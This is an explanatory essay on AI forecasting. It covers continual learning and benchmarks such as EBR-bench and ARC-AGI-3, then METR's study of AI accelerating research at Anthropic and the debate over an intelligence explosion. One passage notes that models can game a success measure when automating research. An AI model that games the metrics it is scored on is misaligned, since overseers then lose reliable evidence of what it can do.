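In practice the context window fills sooner, because files and test results also take up space. An agent that reads three tokens for each one it writes fills the window in less than an hour and a half. The harness then has to delete or summarise some of the contents. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, the agent's own output would come to 360 million tokens, enough to fill the window 360 times.

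The next morning's session starts with the same parameters, the standing instructions and whatever the agent saved to a file. If the agent saved a note about the server, it can restart the server straight away. Otherwise it will probably waste another half hour on the same problem.

### Acting, remembering and improving

Discussions of AI agents often confuse three abilities: acting over many steps, remembering from one session to the next, and improving from experience in a way that lasts. Researchers call the third continual learning.

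| | Acts over many steps | Remembers the next day | Improves lastingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools or saved memory | Hardly | No | No |
| Coding agent with memory files | Yes, for hours or days | What it wrote down | Only as far as its notes help |
| Human employee | Yes, for years | Yes, imperfectly | Yes |

A person can get better at a task without remembering having practised it. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him practise tracing a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved steadily over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. Conversely, an agent can keep a complete record of its failures and still repeat them.

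METR's time horizon measures only the ability to act over many steps, so GPT-5 could have a two-hour horizon and still score zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

### Substitutes for lasting learning

Models can learn a good deal within a context window. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, gave an example in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. When he wrote an essay with a model, he rewrote the model's first few paragraphs because they were bad. After about four paragraphs, the model had learned enough about his style and preferences to make good suggestions, but it lost all of that when the session ended. A larger window would let such a session last longer. However, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a fuller window can make a model perform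 slightly worse.

Agents can also keep notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays unfamiliar puzzle games and saves the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out, and reusable scripts. When notes outgrow the context window, the harness can search them and load only the relevant passages, which is called retrieval. This works well for facts such as the server's address. It works less well when the agent needs a fact but has no reason to search for it, as when nothing has pointed to the test server. Some skills are also hard to write down.

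A harness can handle a full window by deleting the oldest messages, as one prize-winning game player described by ARC Prize, an organisation that runs AI reasoning tests, does. Or it can have the model summarise the session so far, which developers call compaction. Small losses add up when an agent does this repeatedly. If a detail has a 99% chance of surviving each summary, its chance of surviving all 360 in a working year is

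0.99^360 ≈ 2.7%

unless the agent has also saved it somewhere else.

The remaining substitute for continual learning is to retrain the model every few months, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A new version can learn from many users' experience. But a developer has little reason to teach a general model about one company's test server, and the company may not want to share its records.

Could the company retrain its own copy instead? Computing power isn't the main obstacle. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, so training it once on the 360 million tokens an agent writes in a year would take

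6 × 104 billion × 360 million ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is about six and a half days on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, although the model is so big that the company would have to spread the work over many chips. The company would also need to store its own version of the model. The harder problem is improving the model at the job without making it worse at something else.

### Catastrophic forgetting

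When developers train a neural network on something new, it often loses what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to single-digit numbers. When they trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one.

A model with two parameters, u and v, shows how training on a new question can make an old answer wrong. For the old question, the model outputs u + v, and the right answer is 2. For the new question, it outputs u, and the right answer is 3. Suppose training on the old question has set both parameters to 1. Training on only the new question then raises u to 3, so the model's answer to the old question becomes 4. The values u = 3 and v = −1 would get both questions right, but training on only the new question never changes v.

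The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-parameter model, replay finds the solution that works for both. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim and colleagues combined replay with changes to the learning rate, and their models did about as well as models retrained from scratch on all the data. This result is encouraging for periodic updates by the developer, but an agent that learns on the job would need access to suitable old data and would have to keep revisiting it.

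Another approach is to protect the parameters that matter most for old tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), added a penalty to training:

total loss = loss on new task + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ importance × (new value − old value)²

Here λ sets how strongly the method protects old abilities, and the sum covers all the parameters. With this method, one network learned to play several Atari games in sequence, though not as well as separate networks trained on one game each. The two-parameter model helps explain why the single network did worse. Both parameters matter equally for the old question, so a penalty as strong as the new loss stops u at 2. The model then answers 3 to the old question and 2 to the new one, both wrong.

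More recent work changes only a few parameters that the new information uses heavily. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught language models new facts and then tested them on older general-knowledge questions. For the same amount of new learning, scores on the older questions fell by 89% with ordinary training, 71% with training a small set of added parameters, and 11% with the selective method. The improvement is large, but it comes from short experiments on question answering. An agent that lost 11% of its general knowledge with every new batch of facts would lose about half of it after six batches.

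A network that keeps training can also become worse at learning new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of image. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's. When they used continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a small share of the network's least-used units to random values, the network kept learning new tasks without a decline.

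Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of that work, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton thinks the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The image experiment doesn't establish that, because it scored the network only on the task it was learning at the time. The network could have forgotten every earlier pair of images without lowering its score.

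Test-time training adjusts a model's parameters while it is in use. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used it on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, each of which comes with a few solved examples. For each puzzle, they made many variations of the examples and briefly trained the model on them before it answered. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of a public set this way, and accuracy was up to six times that of comparable models without the extra step. The model returned to its original parameters before each new puzzle. An agent that kept every change would also have to deal with catastrophic forgetting.

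### Can agents learn a board game by playing it?

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether agents get better at an unfamiliar task with practice. The agents play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based wilderness exploration game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers up to 21 objectives. In the first version of the test, agents played either 10 or 30 times, could take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count.

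Epoch AI's launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), found that scores stayed roughly flat and far below an expert's score of 20. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started with higher scores.

The agents' worst problem was fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. When the deck runs out, the day in the game ends. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue a round, and random play takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1, so they got about half as many rounds a day as the expert. They also tried few decks, even though experimenting in the practice games carried no penalty and the best deck may yield twice as many objectives as the worst.

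Epoch AI then gave the agents an experienced player's advice. It added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the whole problem. The agents also struggled to act on good ones. (A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.)

Epoch AI has since changed the method to separate learning from initial skill. An agent now gets eight practice playthroughs and then two that count, and its score is the better of those two. Its learning score is that score minus the score the same model gets when it plays only twice, without practice.

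In July, learning scores were zero, within the margin of error, or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two to three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The launch report's headline is therefore out of date. The gains are still modest and seem to stop early. Epoch AI dropped a version with 18 playthroughs because the extra playthroughs made little difference, whereas people may need dozens to master the game.

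All of this learning takes place in notes and summaries, and how an agent handles them can greatly affect its score. When Epoch AI had models summarise their context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower and GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. It accepts, however, that the test probably doesn't show the most that current models could learn.

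GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on over half of its attempts, as Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October. It did this by exploiting one overpowered card that lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same trick, but Epoch AI banned the card to measure broader learning. An agent can record a trick like this in one sentence, while managing fatigue depends on hundreds of small decisions. Frontier models now score higher on average than the median of the 13 people in Epoch AI's study, and occasionally match the best. A high score doesn't imply much learning, though, because a model that starts at 18 objectives can gain only three more.

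### Learning the rules of a new game

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests how quickly an agent learns. The agent plays two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need. Trial and error adds actions and lowers the score, so an agent has to learn from little experience to score well.

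The best models scored below 1% in the spring. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. It found that the test's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the older history instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

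The model's parameters were the same in both conditions, so the harness caused much of what looked like an inability to learn. ARC Prize now reports results both with its standard harness, which preserves only the notes a model chooses to keep, and with an adapter that lets a model use its developer's own system for retaining reasoning. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

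| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

With retained reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The amount of reasoning before each move also made little difference to its score, which was 96.7% with no extra reasoning and between 98% and 100% at every other setting. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across settings, which suggests that much of the extra reasoning went into recovering what the model had already worked out.

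Even with the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 0.4% to 62.7% in less than six months. That is a gain of about 6 in log-odds, compared with about 2.8 in a year for a typical test in the Epoch index. Some of OpenAI's gain may come from training on similar games, but it is now hard to argue that models can't learn anything new while in use.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for lasting improvement, since nothing in it requires an agent to be better at its hundredth game because of the previous 99. The games are small and follow fixed rules, so a good set of notes can hold everything a player needs to know. ARC Prize says that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Some systems that do well on a game also depend on what people have learned about it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

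### Does AGI need continual learning?

Patel argued in June 2025 that models couldn't do most white-collar jobs mainly because they didn't keep learning. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts and find good clips from his podcast. The models did a passable job, but he couldn't use feedback to improve them over time, as he could with a human editor.

Patel compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through notes. A student tries to play and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practised. Even very good notes are unlikely to be enough, because playing an instrument takes practice as well as information. Patel expected summaries to work better in programming, where most of what matters is already text. He gave even odds that by 2032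 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person for any white-collar work.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argue more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is running out of high-quality human data to imitate, and that imitation can't take it far beyond what people already know. They think future agents should learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on real outcomes instead of human opinions. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error.

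AlphaProof is evidence for the value of learning from experience, but not necessarily of learning after release. Developers can give a model a great deal of experience during reinforcement learning and then fix its parameters. Sutton and Javed go further with their big world hypothesis, arguing that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation, so the agent has to keep updating it. Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

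If these arguments are right, something has to keep changing as the agent works, but it doesn't have to be the parameters. The first reply is that larger context windows, better notes and frequent retraining may be enough. Employees don't remember everything they have read or written in a year, so an agent may not need nearly 360 million tokens of context. A good handbook of a few hundred thousand tokens might cover most of what is specific to a job. Results from ARC-AGI-3 support this reply, because an agent with good enough notes can learn a new game faster than people do. Results from EBR-bench support it less, because agents there gained far less from practice, and a job is more like a long and complicated game than a short puzzle.

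AI systems could also learn by pooling the experience of many copies, which people can't do. If 10,000 copies of an agent each work for a day, they collect 10,000 days of experience, or 40 working years. Patel made this point in the same 2025 essay, and thought that AI able to learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent even without further advances in algorithms. Much of the experience would be repetitive, and customers may refuse to share it. But even if each copy learned a hundredth as much per day as a person, the copies together could learn more than that person, provided their experience differed enough.

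The remaining reply is that AI may automate AI research first, and automated researchers could then find better ways to learn. Patel now accepts this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still holds that missing learning abilities limit today's models, and says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematics problems but "can't be my video editor". He nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, because computers can check many results in AI research.

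Other researchers think the difficulty of continual learning could lengthen timelines, but don't expect it to be decisive. In September, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three of them what technical reason would best explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which AI excels at everything people put into a benchmark, but continual learning and broad generalisation prove extremely hard. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman of Thinking Machines agreed that this would be the most likely explanation. He has noticed that a new model often amazes people at first and then "starts to feel dumb after a month or so".

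Whether a fixed model could qualify as AGI also depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues require long-term memory storage, so a model without it can't qualify, no matter how much work it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition and the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone are based on results, so a system that relied entirely on notes instead could meet them if the notes worked well enough.

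### What this means for a trend forecast

A forecaster who thinks the substitutes are enough can use the benchmark trend without adjusting it. If AGI also needs a separate advance in learning, the trend gives only the earliest plausible date, and AGI will arrive later if the advance does.

Suppose a trend implies a 60% chance that AI will match people on all self-contained tasks by 2030. The next table pairs this with invented probabilities of solving continual learning by the same date.

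| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes are enough | 60% | 60% |
| AGI needs continual learning, and the two advances are independent | 60% × 50% | 30% |
| AGI needs continual learning, and AI that succeeds at the tasks helps to solve it | 60% × 80% | 48% |

More data on self-contained tasks would refine the 60% but would not help much in choosing which row to use. The trend could also underestimate progress. If developers solved continual learning after agents were already doing much of the economy's work, millions of copies could start improving from experience at the same time, and ability might jump well above the trend line.

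METR's chart also compares AI with testers who are new to each task, so it leaves out what people gain from experience. This omission matters most in jobs that beginners can't do at all.

Forecasters could instead extrapolate how fast models learn. Patel suggests tracking how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, but the best models have already reached the top of ARC-AGI-3, a test of this kind. EBR-bench's learning scores are closer to what an employer would want to know. So far, they cover only a few months and one game, and ten playthroughs amount to at most 40 hours of human play, about one week in a new job.

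## Will AI that does AI research bring AGI sooner?

Progress in AI comes from people who write code, run experiments and prepare data. A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that this work will keep producing results at about the same pace. But AI now does a growing share of the work. If that share becomes large, the pace of progress will depend on how capable AI already is, and progress will depart from the earlier trend.

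For example, a milestone might be 45 points above today's best model on a capability index that is rising 15 points a year. At that rate, the index would reach it in three years. If AI's help makes each year's progress 50% faster than the last, it would take two years and three months. If discoveries get harder and each year's progress is 20% slower than the last, it would take just over four years. The index rises 15 points in the first year in all three cases, so a year of data wouldn't distinguish between them.

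### The feedback loop

Tom Davidson works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages:

1. **More ability gives more research labour.** Better models can do more of the work that human researchers do, and do it better.
2. **More labour gives more research effort.** Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so ten times the labour may amount to much less than ten times the effort.
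3. **More effort gives more ability.** Researchers find better algorithms and data, which produce better models.

The last stage leads back to the first. Davidson asks whether progress would keep accelerating even if a company got no more chips. People who expect this call it a software-only singularity, or an intelligence explosion.

The answer depends on how quickly research improves software efficiency, the ability developers get from a given amount of compute. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Assuming for now that this doubles research effort, progress accelerates if each doubling of the total effort to date more than doubles efficiency. Progress slows if efficiency less than doubles, because each doubling of total effort requires as much new work as has already been done.

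In the three rounds of the loop below, a company starts at a pace that would double its total research effort in 12 months, and it upgrades its AI researchers at the end of each round.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Efficiency after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 23 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 8 times |
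| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 2.8 times |

In the top row, the second round requires twice as much work as the first, but the upgraded researchers work 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times as fast, so it takes 12 × 2 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 8.5 months. The rounds shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds would take only 41 months in total. In reality, the gains would eventually run out, and the important question is how large they would be by then.

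The table leaves out the need for experiments. If compute matters as much as labour, doubling the labour on fixed chips multiplies effort by only √2, or about 1.4. The top row's second and third rounds then take 14 and 17 months, so the loop slows down instead of speeding up. It would speed up only if each doubling of effort produced more than two doublings of efficiency. But better software can make AI researchers more skilled as well as more numerous. If each doubling of efficiency quadruples their useful labour, this offsets the effect of fixed chips, and the rounds take as long as the table shows.

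### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of this loop took place at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined the company's records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

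METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons why the all-developer figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

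The shape of the speed-up is uncertain too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refits METR's chart and finds that the data also match a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone would be little help in predicting future progress, but this fit still includes a large and lasting acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models still could not make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but that the company's researchers saw "signs of life". *AI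 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help its competitors. METR had stronger grounds for its conclusions than it could publish, but readers have to take much of this on trust.

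Anthropic may have sped up mainly because it started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggests. If so, AI's share of the acceleration could be far below 80%. OpenAI had a similar speed-up in 2024, and nobody credited it to coding agents because they were too weak then. The published scores don't rule out this explanation, though METR's redacted evidence may.

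Anthropic also gave different estimates to different audiences. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, its central estimate was just under two, and it added that it might already have passed that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Forecasters who rely on public statements may therefore be several months behind events inside the company.

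### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, though she did not work on METR's study or see the redacted evidence.

Compute growth at Anthropic did not accelerate, so better software had to provide all of the extra growth in effective compute. If software used to supply half of the growth, measured in doublings, it now has to improve three times as fast:

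0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Software research takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, effort rises with the square root of labour, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times the labour, because the faster pace has already used up some of the easier discoveries. She describes this as giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes in the rest of the world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since they would get in each other's way.

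At the low end of METR's range, progress is 1.3 times as fast. If AI causes 80% of that increase, it speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24, which by the same calculation takes only about twice the labour.

More direct evidence is also mixed. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. But people judge their own speed badly, and METR found that developers who had become slower with AI believed they were faster. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.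 Several lines of evidence make an uplift of at least two times plausible, but the case for ten times depends heavily on METR being right about both the speed-up and its cause.

### The AI Futures Model and its 2026 updates

The AI Futures Model forecasts the timing of this loop. It first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then simulates how increasing automation speeds up research and thereby increases effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate the compute requirement. By August 2026, it could also use coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers) or AI companies' revenue.

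The forecasters prefer coding uplift, and they describe a simple version that anyone can calculate. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extend the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20 for an Automated Coder:

5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. With a starting uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's estimates from its February trial, the date becomes May 2029. With 4, the average in Anthropic's April staff survey, it becomes September 2027.

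In August, the full forecasts for an Automated Coder looked like this:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three methods of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But its members disagreed enormously about the chance of a much later date. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would take more than 44 years, even if companies moved as fast as they could.

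METR's study then changed the forecasts within three months. Lifland and colleagues estimate that it implies AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November. (METR's figures of 1.9 and 80% give about the same number, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) Under even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by then had less than a 4% chance. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

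The group responded with several simple forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher, its milestone for AI that could replace a company's human researchers.

| What the method extends | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste, or skill at choosing what to try, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up from AI that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
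| Research speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Unlike the full model, the first four methods don't include any further speed-up from automation. The February date also becomes later if the forecasters keep only simulations in which the speed-up was 1.2 times in May. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027.

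The five methods give dates that agree quite well, but the methods are much less independent than they sound. Most of them use data from Anthropic, and if METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The surprise itself is ambiguous. If a model gives an outcome a 4% chance and a study then reports that outcome, the study could be wrong. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting a speed-up this large if it was real, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Starting from 4%, the chance that it was real rises to only

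(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

That calculation assumes the old model's 4% was correct, which the forecasters no longer believe. They looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusions. The February date comes from the small fraction of simulations that happened to match the new estimate. If the model was wrong about the last six months, those simulations may also predict the next six poorly.

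### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Patel (2026) reached a similar view in a different way. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI was at most a couple of years, and possibly only months, from matching the best human AI researchers.

Patel's main evidence is the speed of progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Models achieved these results by connecting ideas from different fields and persistently trying many approaches. He thinks a lot of AI research rewards the same approach.

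The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research, because companies mostly want to know whether a method works. A mathematician might value a new theory more than the answer to one obscure question, while an AI company would gladly accept thousands of small improvements that nobody fully understands.

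Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that the transformer could have been invented two years earlier, since many researchers had already identified its central idea, attention, as a useful way to pass information across long sequences. If important inventions can be delayed for years because nobody has combined known ideas, an AI system that was trained on the research literature and can work without breaks might find many more.

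The weakest premise of this argument is that a computer can check AI research about as well as it can check a proof. Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers in a later discussion, points out that someone first has to define a measure of success that a model can't game. She thinks defining that measure is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel answers that good measures already exist. In pretraining, researchers can measure a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. They could also test whether a system trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. General improvements tend to show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, but it also works for text and images of all kinds. Patel adds that improvements in data have come mainly from better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise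 in other fields.

This is a good reply for pretraining, but a system that searched only for lower loss might have missed most of what reinforcement learning has added since GPT-4.

Checking an idea also takes far more compute in AI research than in mathematics. An ordinary computer can verify a formal proof, but a new training method may need a large run to show whether it works at scale. An experiment using 1% of Grok 4's training compute, or 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would occupy OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 (1.7 million H100-equivalents) for about two hours at 40% of peak speed. Even if OpenAI did nothing else, it could run only about 12 such experiments a day. Millions of AI systems doing research could produce ideas much faster than OpenAI could test them at that scale.

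AI systems doing research could test most ideas on small models first, as human researchers do. This saves a lot of compute when the results carry over to large models, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains grew with scale. The analogy with mathematics is therefore strongest for engineering and small experiments, and weakest for deciding which ideas to test in a large training run.

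### Why the gains might shrink

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, though he accepts that AI may become extraordinarily useful long before then.

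The difference comes mostly from the software-only singularity. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that the loop can produce many tenfold gains with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. His scenario packs ten years of progress into six months, which is 20 times the normal pace. METR estimates a pace about twice the normal one, measured while Anthropic's compute was still growing. METR's study is evidence that the loop has started, but only weak evidence that the pace will increase another tenfold.

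Kokotajlo replies that once AI has fully automated research, it will soon overcome many current weaknesses, such as needing so much data to learn. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He could be right, but his reply relies on discoveries nobody has made yet. If learning from little data needs new kinds of real-world experience, faster software research might not help much.

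Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that each round of the loop will be as productive as the last. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he expects friction to slow what looks like exponential progress to something closer to linear. He draws on Paul Allen's idea of a complexity brake, which holds that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

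The loop can speed up even as discoveries get harder. In the three-round example, every doubling of effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but progress still accelerates if efficiency rises quickly enough. Lambert's more specific objection is that AI is best at improving one number at a time. The best human researchers make many improvements work together, and most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. An AI that finds a hundred separate improvements may therefore deliver much less than their sum.

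This objection fits the evidence on judgement-heavy tasks, where AI does worse than on tasks a computer can score. Lambert has still come to expect a great deal of automation. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) wrote in October that it is reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research for the current class of models within two to three years. He thinks AI will soon be superhuman at making chips run efficiently, but he expects companies to capture most of the easy savings in a few years without getting a fundamentally different kind of model. He and Patel expect similar progress in automating research and disagree mainly about whether the automated work will lead to AI that is good at everything.

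### What if experiments are the bottleneck?

Compute for experiments could limit the speed-up even if AIs are excellent researchers. Suppose a project takes four weeks of thinking and coding and one week of waiting for experimental results. If AI makes the labour ten times as fast, the project takes 1.4 weeks instead of five, a speed-up of 3.6 times. Even if the labour took no time, the project would still take a week, so the speed-up cannot exceed five times.

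Davidson thinks a cap of this kind is plausible, at several times today's pace. METR's findings count against only the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps unless compute growth accelerates too. AI researchers could raise the cap by choosing better experiments or making each one use less compute, but nobody knows by how much.

Davidson has therefore revised his views of the three stages by different amounts. He now thinks AI ability produces research labour much more readily than he did before, since about two years' worth of index progress seems to have produced a very large increase in labour. He is only slightly more optimistic about turning labour into effort. For the last stage, from effort to ability, he reasons that anyone who doubts AI's role in the speed-up should conclude that ordinary research has become more productive, unless other inputs also grew faster. That inference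 is shaky if nostalgebraist is right, because the arrival of one very productive method, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, needn't mean that the next doubling of effort will be as productive. Davidson thinks the question of an intelligence explosion "could still go either way".

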